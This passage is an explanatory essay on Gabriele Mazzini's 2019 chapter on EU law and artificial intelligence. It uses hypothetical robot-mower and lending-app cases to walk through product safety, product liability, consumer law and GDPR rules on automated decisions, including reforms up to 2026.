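# Gabriele Mazzini's 2019 chapter on governing artificial intelligence under EU law

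## The chapter, its author and the law it starts from

"A system of governance for Artificial Intelligence" (the first half of its title) is a 2019 book chapter of about fifty pages by Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer who was then an official of the European Commission, the body that proposes new EU laws. It covers the EU law that already applied to artificial intelligence in product safety, product liability, consumer protection and personal data. The EU then had no general law on AI, and its legislators had written most of the rules in those fields for other things, such as machines, toys, shops and databases.

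The main reason to go back to the chapter is that Mazzini went on to design and co-draft the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI. The chapter records how one of the Act's main drafters sorted the existing law before there was a draft. The Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021. It included a system of pre-market checks that, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out, the Commission had adapted from product safety law. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

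The following account of the chapter is based on its detailed table of contents and on Mazzini's statements elsewhere, not on its full text. The headings and page numbers show which questions he took up and roughly how much space he gave each, but not how he answered them.

### The volume and the conference

The chapter runs from page 245 to about page 298 of a collection that C.H. Beck and Nomos published under the full title *Digital Revolution – New Challenges for Law*. Its editors, De Franceschi and Schulze (2019), in *Digital Revolution*, brought together twenty contributions on subjects from digital inheritance to Bitcoin. Mazzini's is by far the longest, at about a sixth of the book. It is also the only one in its part, which has the heading "The Approach of the European Commission on Artificial Intelligence". (The online edition of De Franceschi and Schulze carries the date 2020,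 but it is the same book.)

The collection grew out of a conference at Mogliano Veneto, in northern Italy, on 19 and 20 April 2018. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that works to improve European law, hosted it through its special interest group on digital law. Academics and people from EU institutions and national governments attended. According to the preface, the book's chapters are the papers the speakers gave there.

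The contents list has another contributor discussing a directive from 2019, so at least some contributors evidently went on revising after the conference. This matters for dating Mazzini's chapter, because EU policy and law changed soon afterwards. On 25 April 2018, five days after the conference closed, the Commission adopted its first AI strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". The strategy is a "communication", the EU's term for a non-binding policy paper that sets out what the Commission means to do. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, began to apply. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (2026) adds two more steps from 2018: a declaration in which 25 European countries agreed to cooperate on AI, and a coordinated plan from the Commission to give national AI strategies a common framework.

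When the book went to press in 2019, the official "approach" named in its part heading consisted of plans, funding and ethical guidelines, with no legislation on AI.

### Mazzini at the Commission

Before joining the Commission, Mazzini worked at the EU's Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the European Parliament's legal service from 2004 to 2009, according to a speaker's biography (European Angel Summit, *Gabriele Mazzini*). He then spent eight years in the United States, five of them working for the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in sub-Saharan Africa. He told the management scholar Sampsa Samila in an interview that he became interested in technology and policy while working for the project (Samila, 2024, *Artificial intelligence in Europe*).

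He joined the Commission in August 2017 to work on the legal questions that new technologies raise. From there the order of events is:

- April 2018: the Commission adopts its AI strategy, the first of the AI initiatives that Mazzini helped to shape and carry out.
- 2019: the chapter appears.
- February 2020: the Commission publishes its White Paper on AI, a consultation document on possible regulation, with Mazzini as a co-author.
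- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- July 2024: Mazzini leaves the Commission, a few weeks before the Act enters into force.

According to his European Angel Summit biography, Mazzini designed and co-drafted the proposal for the Act. CERRE's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile by a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls him the "architect and lead author" of the proposal, and EY's *Gabriele Mazzini* uses the same phrase for the Act itself. It is safer to credit him only with the proposal, because the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must agree on any Commission proposal before it becomes law, and they changed this one a great deal. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview with a venture capital firm published by Spence, Mazzini said that the final version had moved a long way from the initial vision. Any comparison between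 the chapter and his later work should therefore start from the 2021 proposal.

### Whose view is it?

The chapter is almost certainly not a statement of Commission policy, though a Commission official wrote it and it appears under a heading about the Commission's approach. The Commission takes positions through documents that the commissioners adopt together, like the April 2018 strategy, not through chapters in academic collections. The contents list gives only Mazzini's name. The part heading is most likely the editors' label for the one contribution by someone who worked on the Commission's AI policy.

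The dates also suggest that the chapter is most fairly read as the analysis of a well-placed lawyer writing in his own name. In *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, Mazzini and the legal scholar Filippo Bagni (2023) traced the political mandate for a binding law on AI to the guidelines that Ursula von der Leyen issued for the 2019–2024 Commission as its incoming president. The preface to the book containing his chapter is dated July 2019, so Mazzini must have written most or all of the chapter before the Commission had a policy of regulating AI that an official could have set out. He told Spence that by the time of the decision to regulate, in 2019, he had already spent years on AI's legal implications, and the chapter dates from those years.

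### Some EU law

EU legislation comes in two main forms. A *regulation*, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, applies directly and in the same words in every member state. A *directive* sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law. In 2019 the EU's rules on product liability and most of its consumer law were directives, so a person with a claim relied on a national statute and went to a national court. Member states do most of the enforcement in either case. Mazzini told Samila that Brussels develops the harmonised laws and the member states, with some exceptions, enforce them.

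The EU harmonises safety rules to support the single market. If each country had its own rules for robot lawnmowers, for example, a manufacturer would have to meet a different set in each country where it sold them. Common rules let the product circulate between countries and give buyers some reason to trust it.

A second distinction, between preventing harm and compensating for it, matters more for the chapter. Under product safety law, the lawnmower's maker must meet certain requirements before selling it and while it stays on sale, and an authority can order it off the market even if it has never hurt anyone. Product liability law applies once the mower has injured someone. The injured person can then claim compensation from the producer without proving carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

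Lawyers often call these approaches *ex ante* and *ex post*. They are partly substitutes. A legal system can let products onto the market quickly and rely on lawsuits to deal with the bad ones, or it can check more at the start and have fewer lawsuits. Mazzini told Samila that the United States leans towards remedies after the fact, while Europe, which is more averse to risk, leans towards prevention, and that this may hold innovation back. But the EU uses both. A Commission report on AI, safety and liability, available through EU Monitor, treats safety and liability rules as one framework for protecting consumers and giving businesses legal certainty.

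Consumer law and data protection law apply both before and after something goes wrong. They consist mostly of duties that a business owes in advance (to inform, to deal fairly, to have a legal ground for using someone's data), with remedies for when it fails to meet them.

Finally, most of this law is *technology-neutral*. Its rules refer to "products", "traders" or "personal data" rather than particular technologies, so AI was already subject to EU law in 2019. A mower with a neural network in it was still a product, and a bank that used machine learning to score loan applicants was still processing personal data. Mazzini and Bagni write more generally that EU rules on fundamental rights, data protection, product safety, services and liability already applied to AI systems, whether or not they mentioned AI.

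But a neutrally worded rule can formally apply to a new technology and still rest on assumptions that don't hold for it.

### Where AI strains it

Four such assumptions matter here, and each corresponds to a feature of AI systems.

A producer's liability traditionally depends on the state of the product when it went on the market, which assumes that the product stays the same after it is sold. Some AI systems go on learning in use, so a robot mower may behave differently in the garden than it did when it left the factory. In practice, many makers train a model, freeze it and send out changes later as software updates. This raises much the same legal difficulty, because a fault can appear that was not there on the day of sale.

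An engineer can usually tell why a blade snapped, but even the developers of a machine-learning model may be unable to trace a particular output to a cause. This opacity is hardest on whoever has to prove something. Mazzini and Bagni describe it in credit scoring. Banks' newer models take in more information than the old ones and pick up non-linear relations between variables. Banks can also run several models and keep whichever predicts best. These methods are more accurate but less transparent, so a rejected applicant may get no usable explanation.

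*A person decides how the product behaves.* The more autonomously a system acts, the less its behaviour follows from any particular instruction by its maker or user. Montagnani, Najjar and Davola, three scholars of commercial and economic law, link the growing autonomy of self-learning systems to unpredictability, and see risks in it for both providers and users of AI. Autonomy also makes it harder to say what counts as a fault, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than a person, but different ones, is not obviously defective.

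AI systems depend on data, and part of their value lies in inferring things that nobody supplied, such as how likely someone is to default on a loan. Data protection law has clear rules for information that people hand over, such as an address typed into a form, but it is less clear how far the same rules apply to a prediction about that person.

The European Law Institute, which also held the Mogliano conference, gives a different list in its *Public Consultation on Civil Liability*: complexity, autonomy, opacity, vulnerability and openness. Vulnerability and openness concern products that stay connected to outside networks, data and updates, as plenty of software without AI does. Many of the legal problems here come from software in general, and AI makes them worse.

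### How the chapter is laid out

The table follows the headings and page numbers that De Franceschi and Schulze print in their contents list.

| Part of the chapter | Starts on page | Approximate length | Questions in the headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 245 | 4 pages | none |
| Product safety | 249 | 9 pages | tension between safety law and AI; AI safety; how safety relates to risk |
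| Product liability | 258 | 8 pages | the concept of defect; burden of proof; the later-defect defence |
| Consumer protection | 266 | 10 pages | the average consumer; information duties; contractual fairness |
| Personal data | 276 | 20 pages | automated decisions about individuals, from the meaning of "identification" to a right of explanation |
| Conclusions | 296 | 3 pages | none |

The strains described above turn up in the headings fairly directly. A defence for defects that arise later is where a changing product causes trouble, and the burden of proof is where opacity does. (That pairing is an inference from the headings. Mazzini may have organised the argument differently.)

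Surprisingly, the chapter gives personal data twenty pages, more than safety and liability together. Sixteen of those pages are under one heading on automated decisions. Product safety, which later supplied the model for the AI Act, gets less than half as much space as personal data. The most likely explanation is that the GDPR was new and its rules on automated decisions were the closest thing in general EU law to rules about AI.

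The editors' introduction to the volume discusses the liability of both the producer and the *operator*, the person or company that runs an AI system, but Mazzini's headings cover only the producer. This fits a chapter about EU law, because the EU had harmonised product liability and left most other liability to the member states, as the Commission acknowledges in its report on EU Monitor. But a victim in 2019 might well have had a better claim against the operator, under national law, than any claim covered in the chapter's eight pages on liability.

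### Did Mazzini call for a new law?

The phrase "a system of governance" in the title could mean that the existing rules together already form a system for governing AI. It could also mean a system still to be built, with the points of friction between AI and current law showing what it would need. The contents list favours the first reading, though not decisively. All four main parts deal with fields of law that already existed, and no heading mentions a new authority, a new statute or a catalogue of requirements for AI developers. A later footnote by Mazzini and Bagni is consistent with that reading, citing the chapter as an analysis of the fields of EU law "relevant and potentially applicable to AI".

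On the other hand, the chapter has a heading on "the risk of tension between EU product safety law and AI", which suggests that Mazzini did not think the old rules fitted perfectly. The conclusions run to three pages, which is enough space for a recommendation but not for the design of a new law. If Mazzini thought a new law was necessary, he had some reason, as an official, not to say so in print before the Commission had decided.

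The question therefore remains open, and the 2021 proposal cannot settle it. By 2023 Mazzini certainly held both that existing law applied to AI and that AI's particular challenges justified a separate law. These views are compatible, but the chapter's headings are firm evidence only for the first.

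## Safety, risk and defect: AI as a product

Mazzini's chapter first takes up product safety and product liability, and an invented accident can test both. Suppose a family buys a robot lawnmower in April. It has a camera, and its software stops the blade when what might be a person or an animal appears ahead. The software also learns from use. Each time the mower stops for something harmless, such as tall grass, and the owner presses "continue", it becomes slightly less likely to stop the next time. By August it no longer stops for a four-year-old sitting on the lawn, and the blade injures her foot.

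Nobody tampered with the mower, and in April it passed every test.

### Safety as acceptable risk

In 2019, some kinds of product, including machinery such as robot mowers, had their own EU safety laws. A general directive from 2001 required all consumer products to be safe. According to the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which came out with the White Paper that Mazzini co-wrote, machinery makers had to ensure that a fault in the control software did not create a hazard, and had to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

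None of this meant that products had to be free of risk, since a mower, for example, needs a blade. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation that replaced the 2001 directive, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard will cause harm and the severity of that harm. A "safe product" presents either no risk or only the minimum risks that go with its use, provided they are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. A mower that bumps an ankle once a week may therefore be safe, while one that cuts a foot in one garden out of ten thousand may not be. The regulation gives no formula for combining probability and severity and no figure for acceptable risk, so makers have to judge, usually with the help of technical standards.

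In EU law, calling a product safe means judging how much risk people should accept from it. Mazzini probably had this in mind with the heading "The inherent relationship between safety and risk", which covers the longest part of his safety section, according to the contents list of De Franceschi and Schulze.

The two pages before that are headed "AI safety", a term also used in machine-learning research, where it means the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing unintended harm, such as harm that results when designers give a system the wrong objective. The mower is a small example, because its software learned to avoid needless stops and then failed to make a necessary one. Mazzini put "AI safety" under the heading about a risk of tension between product safety law and AI, so he was most likely asking how this technical problem affects the legal check. Nothing in the headings suggests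 the wider sense of the term, which includes catastrophes caused by very capable systems.

The tension is easiest to see in the definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose the maker estimates before sale that the mower will fail to stop for a person once in ten million hours. Learning doesn't change how severe an injury would be, because the blade is the same, but it can make the failure a thousand times more likely while the maker's assessment still contains the original estimate.

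The European Commission accepted in its 2020 report that this could happen. Producers already had to consider a product's use over its whole lifetime, but only as far as they could predict its behaviour. The Commission suggested a second risk assessment for products that change in important ways after sale, and noted that railway law already had a procedure for vehicles modified after certification.

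The problem is real but easy to overstate. The mower's maker could not have predicted every garden, but it chose the learning rule, and before sale it could have considered how far the mower's readiness to stop might fall and set a minimum. A pre-sale check can therefore cover the learning process, though not everything the machine will learn. Connected products are also easier to correct. The Commission's report describes a 2017 recall in which a smartphone maker used a software update to cut the battery capacity of dangerous phones to zero, so that people would stop using them. A mower maker could similarly switch off learning in every connected mower overnight, but only once it knew that something was wrong.

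The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024, according to the European Union's guidelines for businesses. Article 6 now lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors for judging whether it is safe. Article 9 requires manufacturers to analyse the risks before sale and keep the technical documentation up to date. Under Article 13, anyone else who substantially modifies a product, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if it affects safety, was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count.

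The main rules for the mower are in machinery law, which the EU rewrote separately in 2023. As EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains, the general regulation only fills gaps for products with their own safety law, and Articles 9 and 13 do not apply to such products. Even if they did, Article 13 would cover a firm that resold mowers with its own software in them, but it would do much less about a mower that its original maker's software changes, because the maker is already responsible for it. Article 9 also lacks the second risk assessment that the Commission had suggested.

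### Was the mower defective?

In 2019, the child's family would have sought compensation under national law based on *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). Liability under the directive does not require fault, so the case would have depended largely on whether the mower was defective. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect", taking all circumstances into account, including how the producer presented the product, what use one could reasonably expect, and when the producer put it into circulation.

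The test is objective. It depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what this family hoped for. That is simple enough to apply to a snapped blade, but with a learning system it is unclear what the product should be compared with. Suppose robot mowers as a group injure fewer children than mowers pushed by people. The maker can then argue that the public got more safety than it was entitled to, and some legal scholars propose judging an AI product by its average performance instead of by one failure. The family will answer that any attentive adult would have seen a child sitting on the lawn in daylight. The 1985 text does not settle which comparison is right. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that people are entitled to expect safety from AI products, "whether they are automatic lawnmowers or surgery robots", but it did not say how much.

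Mazzini spends four of his eight pages on liability discussing the concept of defect, more than he gives any other part. That would make sense if he thought the main difficulty lay there.

The directive also left doubt about software, because it defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity. Software built into the mower was part of the mower, but if the family had downloaded a navigation app from another company, it was unclear whether the app was a product.

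The replacement is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024). Article 4 settles the second doubt by listing software as a product. The recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them as articles do, add that software counts whether it sits on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

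The European Union kept the old test for defect but lengthened the list of circumstances courts must consider. Under Article 7, these now include the effect of a product's ability to go on learning after sale and the relevant safety requirements. A product that lacks the safety required by law is defective. Two of the recitals closely fit the mower example. Under one, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under the other, reasonably foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so telling users in the manual to keep children off the lawn would not protect the maker from liability.

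The comparison problem remains because no article specifies whether a court should compare the mower with a person, another mower or a fleet average. But the recital on unexpected behaviour makes it hard for a maker to treat an injury as a normal consequence of using a machine that learns.

### Who has to prove what

Article 4 of the 1985 directive requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The child's injury is easy to prove. To prove the defect, her family must show that the mower should have stopped. The best evidence is the software's record of what the camera captured, how the system classified it, and how far the mower's tendency to stop had fallen since April. If that record was kept, the maker has it, and the family would need an expert to interpret it.

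In 2020 the European Commission described this as a practical barrier, because victims might be unable to afford the expertise and might have no access to the algorithm and data unless the party they wanted to sue cooperated. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) came to a similar view through case studies of delivery drones, robots in education and cleaning robots, which are similar to the mower. They concluded that liability rules needed revision to lighten the victim's burden.

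Mazzini discusses the burden of proof in about two pages. In 2019, how hard it was to prove a defect depended heavily on the country, because the directive left the rules of evidence to national law, and some national courts were more willing than others to infer a defect from the accident itself.

The new directive leaves the burden on the claimant but gives her several ways to discharge it. In the mower case they would work roughly in this order:

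1. The family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as photographs, medical records and a neighbour's account. Under Article 9 the court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker does not disclose it, the court presumes that the mower was defective. It presumes the same if the family shows that the mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
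3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the injury is of a kind that typically goes with such a defect.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The European Union explains in the recitals that it wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, which would have required the maker to prove its mower safe after any plausible complaint. Under the recitals, a claimant can also show that her case is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works, which helps the family a good deal.

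How much the second step helps depends on what courts accept as an "obvious malfunction". The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A mower that runs into a sitting child seems comparable, but the maker could reply that no detection system catches everything and that a missed detection is a known limit of the machine. If a court agreed, the family would have to rely on the disclosed evidence or on the fourth step.

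### A defect that came later

In 2019, a producer could escape liability even for a proven defect under Article 7(b) of the 1985 directive, by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Mazzini gave only this one of the directive's six defences its own heading, and he discussed it there in no more than about a page.

The defence makes sense for a blade guard that an owner bends. With the learning mower, the result depends on how one describes the defect. The maker will say that the defect was a failure to stop for a child, and that the mower still stopped for children in April. The family will say that the defect was a learning rule with no lower limit, which was in the mower when it left the factory. Both descriptions are accurate. The family's seems better, because the August behaviour followed from the April design without anyone interfering,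 but a court in 2019 would have found nothing in the text to support that choice. The family's case would also have been harder if a faulty update in July had caused the trouble. In 2020 the European Commission expected that producers might use the defence more often.

The European Union has kept the defence in Article 11 but made it unavailable for most software. A manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Control covers components that the manufacturer supplies or agrees to, and includes the mere ability to send updates. The recitals explicitly mention machine-learning algorithms. So the mower's maker is liable under either description of the defect, and the argument over April and August matters much less. One reason for this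 rule, from Buiten (2022), is that autonomous systems shift control from users towards producers.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market. According to the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, which restarts this period because the law then treats the product as newly put on the market.

The maker could still argue that the parents never installed an update that would have fixed the fault. The recitals support this to a degree, since they treat an owner's failure to install an update as beyond the manufacturer's control. The maker could also argue that the parents' carelessness should reduce the child's claim, but if the mower was defective in any case, it is not obvious that it would. Article 13 allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom *she* is responsible,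 and a four-year-old is not responsible for her parents.

The other argument is the development risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Patti's chapter on autonomous vehicles, in the same volume as Mazzini's, has a heading on eliminating it. The EU kept the defence, though member states may exclude it, and the test now counts knowledge gained throughout the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control. The defence fits poorly with the recital on unexpected behaviour. A maker might say that nobody could have foreseen what this mower learned, but a court may well reject the defence because engineers have long known that learning systems can develop unwanted behaviour.

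### Claims against someone other than the producer

If a gardening firm had been running the mower for the family, the child might have a claim against the firm under national law, but would usually have to prove that the firm was at fault. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and has since done so. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's rules.

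The withdrawal matters most for people with no physical injury. The new product liability rules cover death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. According to the recitals, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to liability. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 handbook chapter, separates "safety risks" from "fundamental rights risks" in its subtitle. A job applicant rejected by a biased system faces the second kind of risk and has no claim under product liability law.

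### Were the old rules flexible enough?

The EU could arguably have left the 1985 directive alone. Its test for defect refers to all circumstances, and judges could have counted a product's ability to learn among them without any new article. Courts could also have found the defect in how the product was designed to learn, which would have defeated the producer's defence that the defect arose after the product was put into circulation. Several national legal systems already had ways to ease a victim's burden of proof. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that existing laws could in principle cope with the new technologies.

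The same sentence also contained the counterargument that the combined effect of AI's features could leave some victims without compensation they deserved. This is convincing on proof and timing, but less so on the meaning of defect. A flexible standard is little use to a claimant who can't see the evidence, and no interpretation of "all circumstances" would have required the manufacturer to hand over its logs. The defence that a defect arose later was tied to a date, so judges had less room to interpret it than the test for defect. The old wording on the meaning of defect has largely survived, which suggests that it was never the main obstacle.

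Others doubt that the reform goes far enough. A study for the European Parliament (2025) has one heading on the old directive's "failure" to ensure compensation and another on how reputation, not liability rules, deters producers. Its heading on the new directive refers to an "unaltered liability rule", and the child must indeed still establish a defect, even if presumptions help her.

The old rules will also remain in use for some time. The new directive applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. (The directive as first published covered only products launched after that date, which left those launched on the day itself under neither directive. The EU corrected this in May 2026.) If the family's mower reached the market in April 2026, the 1985 directive governs the claim, including the later-defect defence. The family could in principle sue until April 2036, provided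 it did so within three years of learning of the injury, the defect and the producer's identity.

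## Consumers, personal data and automated decisions

Unlike product liability law, consumer law and data protection law sometimes help people whom an AI system overcharges or turns down for a loan. Mazzini's chapter covers these two areas of law in its next thirty pages.

In a hypothetical case, a nurse named Ana installs a lending app in May 2026 and lets it read her phone. The app's model uses her location, her other apps, the times of her calls and how often her battery runs flat to predict how reliably she will repay a loan. It also predicts when she is most likely to accept an offer, which is late at night in the week before payday. On one such night, the app offers her €500 at an interest rate calculated for her alone, well above what most customers pay, and she accepts. When she applies for €2,000 in December, the app refuses within seconds and gives no reason.

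### The average consumer

The late-night offer falls under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, roughly by leading them into a deal they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, a description the EU Court of Justice had settled on by 1998, in a case about egg labels. The test is not statistical, so a judge can decide how such a person would react without relying on a survey.

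If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. The directive also protects groups that a trader can foresee are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".

These rules give Ana little protection, even though the lender has found the time of day when she makes bad decisions. A notification at 11.40 p.m. would not cloud the average consumer's judgement, and Ana is not infirm, old or credulous. A separate rule covers traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement, but being short of money before payday probably isn't grave enough.

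The average-consumer standard can still protect an individual consumer if the group it refers to is narrowed. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, which does not bind courts, a highly personalised practice can be judged by its effect on the single person it targeted, though "average" then has little meaning. The Court of Justice was more cautious in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside personal loans. An Italian court had asked whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect what behavioural economists know about the limits of rationality. The Court kept the old definition, but added that it does not exclude the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions.

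BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked for a new definition of the average consumer in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the technology industry, had already objected that redefining the term would create vague standards and upend settled principles of EU law. The objection is fair for ordinary traders, because a shop cannot know what each customer finds hard to resist and so needs a standard that does not depend on the individual. It is much weaker for a lender that has built a model of the individual.

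On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the directive's substance but widens the test of vulnerability to include any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out. Ana's lender already has the data, so it could hardly claim not to know, but she would still have to count as vulnerable. The Commission left out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although it had favoured one in its impact assessment.

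In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against personalised prices. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions, so the 2005 directive still applies. The EU is still debating the concept of the average consumer, seven years after Mazzini made it the first heading of his consumer section.

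### Information duties and contractual fairness

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lists what a trader must tell a consumer before they make a contract online, such as the total price and any right to withdraw. In November 2019, a few months after the date on the preface to Mazzini's book, the EU added a requirement to tell consumers when the trader has used automated decision-making to personalise the price. This requirement has applied since May 2022.

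The duty is limited, since the trader need not say which data it used or what other customers pay. It also did not cover financial services, so it did not help Ana in May. For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to tell consumers when automated processing has shaped a personalised offer, but member states did not have to apply it until 20 November 2026. Even with the notice, Ana might well have accepted. Information duties are based on the assumption that people who know more choose better, but the lender chose a moment when she was unlikely to weigh anything up.

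Contractual fairness, Mazzini's third heading on consumers, most likely refers to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which applies to terms the parties have not individually negotiated. Such a term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. A model calculated Ana's terms for her individually, but she did not negotiate them because she had no chance to influence them.

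She still can't use the directive to challenge the interest rate itself. Courts may not review whether a price is fair if the contract states it in plain language, and the EU has not changed that exemption since 2019. But a court could review a clause that let the lender keep reading her phone and raise the rate whenever her score fell. The directive allows lenders to reserve the right to change a rate for a valid reason, if they tell the customer promptly and let her end the contract. A judge would have to decide whether a flat phone battery is a valid reason.

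### Do the predictions count as personal data?

The GDPR applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Mazzini began with what "identification" means. Ana's lender knows her name, so the question matters more for other companies, such as a firm that receives customers' phone records, with codes in place of names, to train the model.

By 2019 the Court of Justice had already held, in *Breyer* (2016), that whether data are personal depends on the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. It developed this test in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), after the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. But the agency could still identify the people who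 wrote the comments, so it had to tell them in advance who would receive their comments. Similarly, Ana's lender must tell her about the modelling firm, even if that firm could never work out who she is.

In November 2025 the Commission tried to write this approach into the GDPR by proposing that information would not be personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the board of national data protection authorities and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying that it did not follow the case law and would narrow the concept of personal data. They were right on at least one point, because the Commission's text added that information does not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify someone, whereas the Court had held that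 passing data to such a recipient can make them personal for the sender too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the change, partly on the grounds that it would be unwise to let the body that enforces the law define its scope.

The member states sided with the authorities. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position the Council agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coding data. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.

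Mazzini next discusses the legal status of the knowledge that AI systems generate. Ana never told the lender that she was unreliable, so it is unclear whether that prediction counts as her personal data. The case law was divided when he wrote. In 2014 the Court of Justice had held that an immigration official's legal analysis of an application was not the applicant's personal data, but in *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's "reliability", which suggests that Ana's score is covered.

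Later rulings have largely confirmed this. In *SCHUFA* (2023), discussed below, the Court treated producing a credit score as profiling. In 2022 it had held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly, as when a spouse's name reveals someone's sexual orientation. So if the app inferred from Ana's weekly trips to a clinic that she was ill, the stricter rules on health data would apply.

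The GDPR does not cover everything in a lender's model. A general pattern, such as that people with flat phone batteries default more often, is not personal data about a borrower until the lender applies it to her. She also has weaker rights over the resulting score than over data such as her address. She can ask to see the score, but it is unclear when she could have it corrected, since repaying the loan would not prove that a predicted 30 per cent chance of default was wrong.

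### Article 22

Mazzini then discusses Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Mazzini has no heading for legal authorisation, perhaps because it depends mostly on national law.

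The phrase "right not to be subject" left some doubt about whether a lender could make automated decisions until the customer objected. The Court of Justice resolved that doubt in *SCHUFA*, holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so Ana need not invoke it.

*SCHUFA* also changed the meaning of "solely", which the chapter discusses for about a page. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be accountable for the score, because the agency would say that it made no decision and the bank would say that it did not know how the score was calculated.

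In Ana's case no human took part, so the refusal was clearly automated. Hiring someone to click "confirm" on every refusal would do little to change that, because data protection authorities said in 2018 that the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. *SCHUFA* strictly concerns a score that one company produces and another uses, but it would be odd if a lender could escape the rule by doing its own scoring. The Court did not say how much weight a score must carry before a bank "draws strongly" on it, so national courts will have to decide.

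The refusal easily counts as a significant effect, because the GDPR's recitals list the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under the 2018 guidelines, a personalised price can also have a significant effect if it is so high that it keeps someone from getting the product. Ana paid more but still got the loan, so Article 22 may not cover the May offer.

The lender might justify the December refusal by arguing that automation was *necessary* for the contract. The Court has read similar words elsewhere in the GDPR strictly, holding that processing is necessary only if the company could not perform the main part of the contract without it. This reading weakens the lender's argument, since banks made loans for centuries without automated decisions. The lender could reply that it receives thousands of small applications a day and could not afford to have people read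 them. The 2018 guidelines partly support that argument for high volumes.

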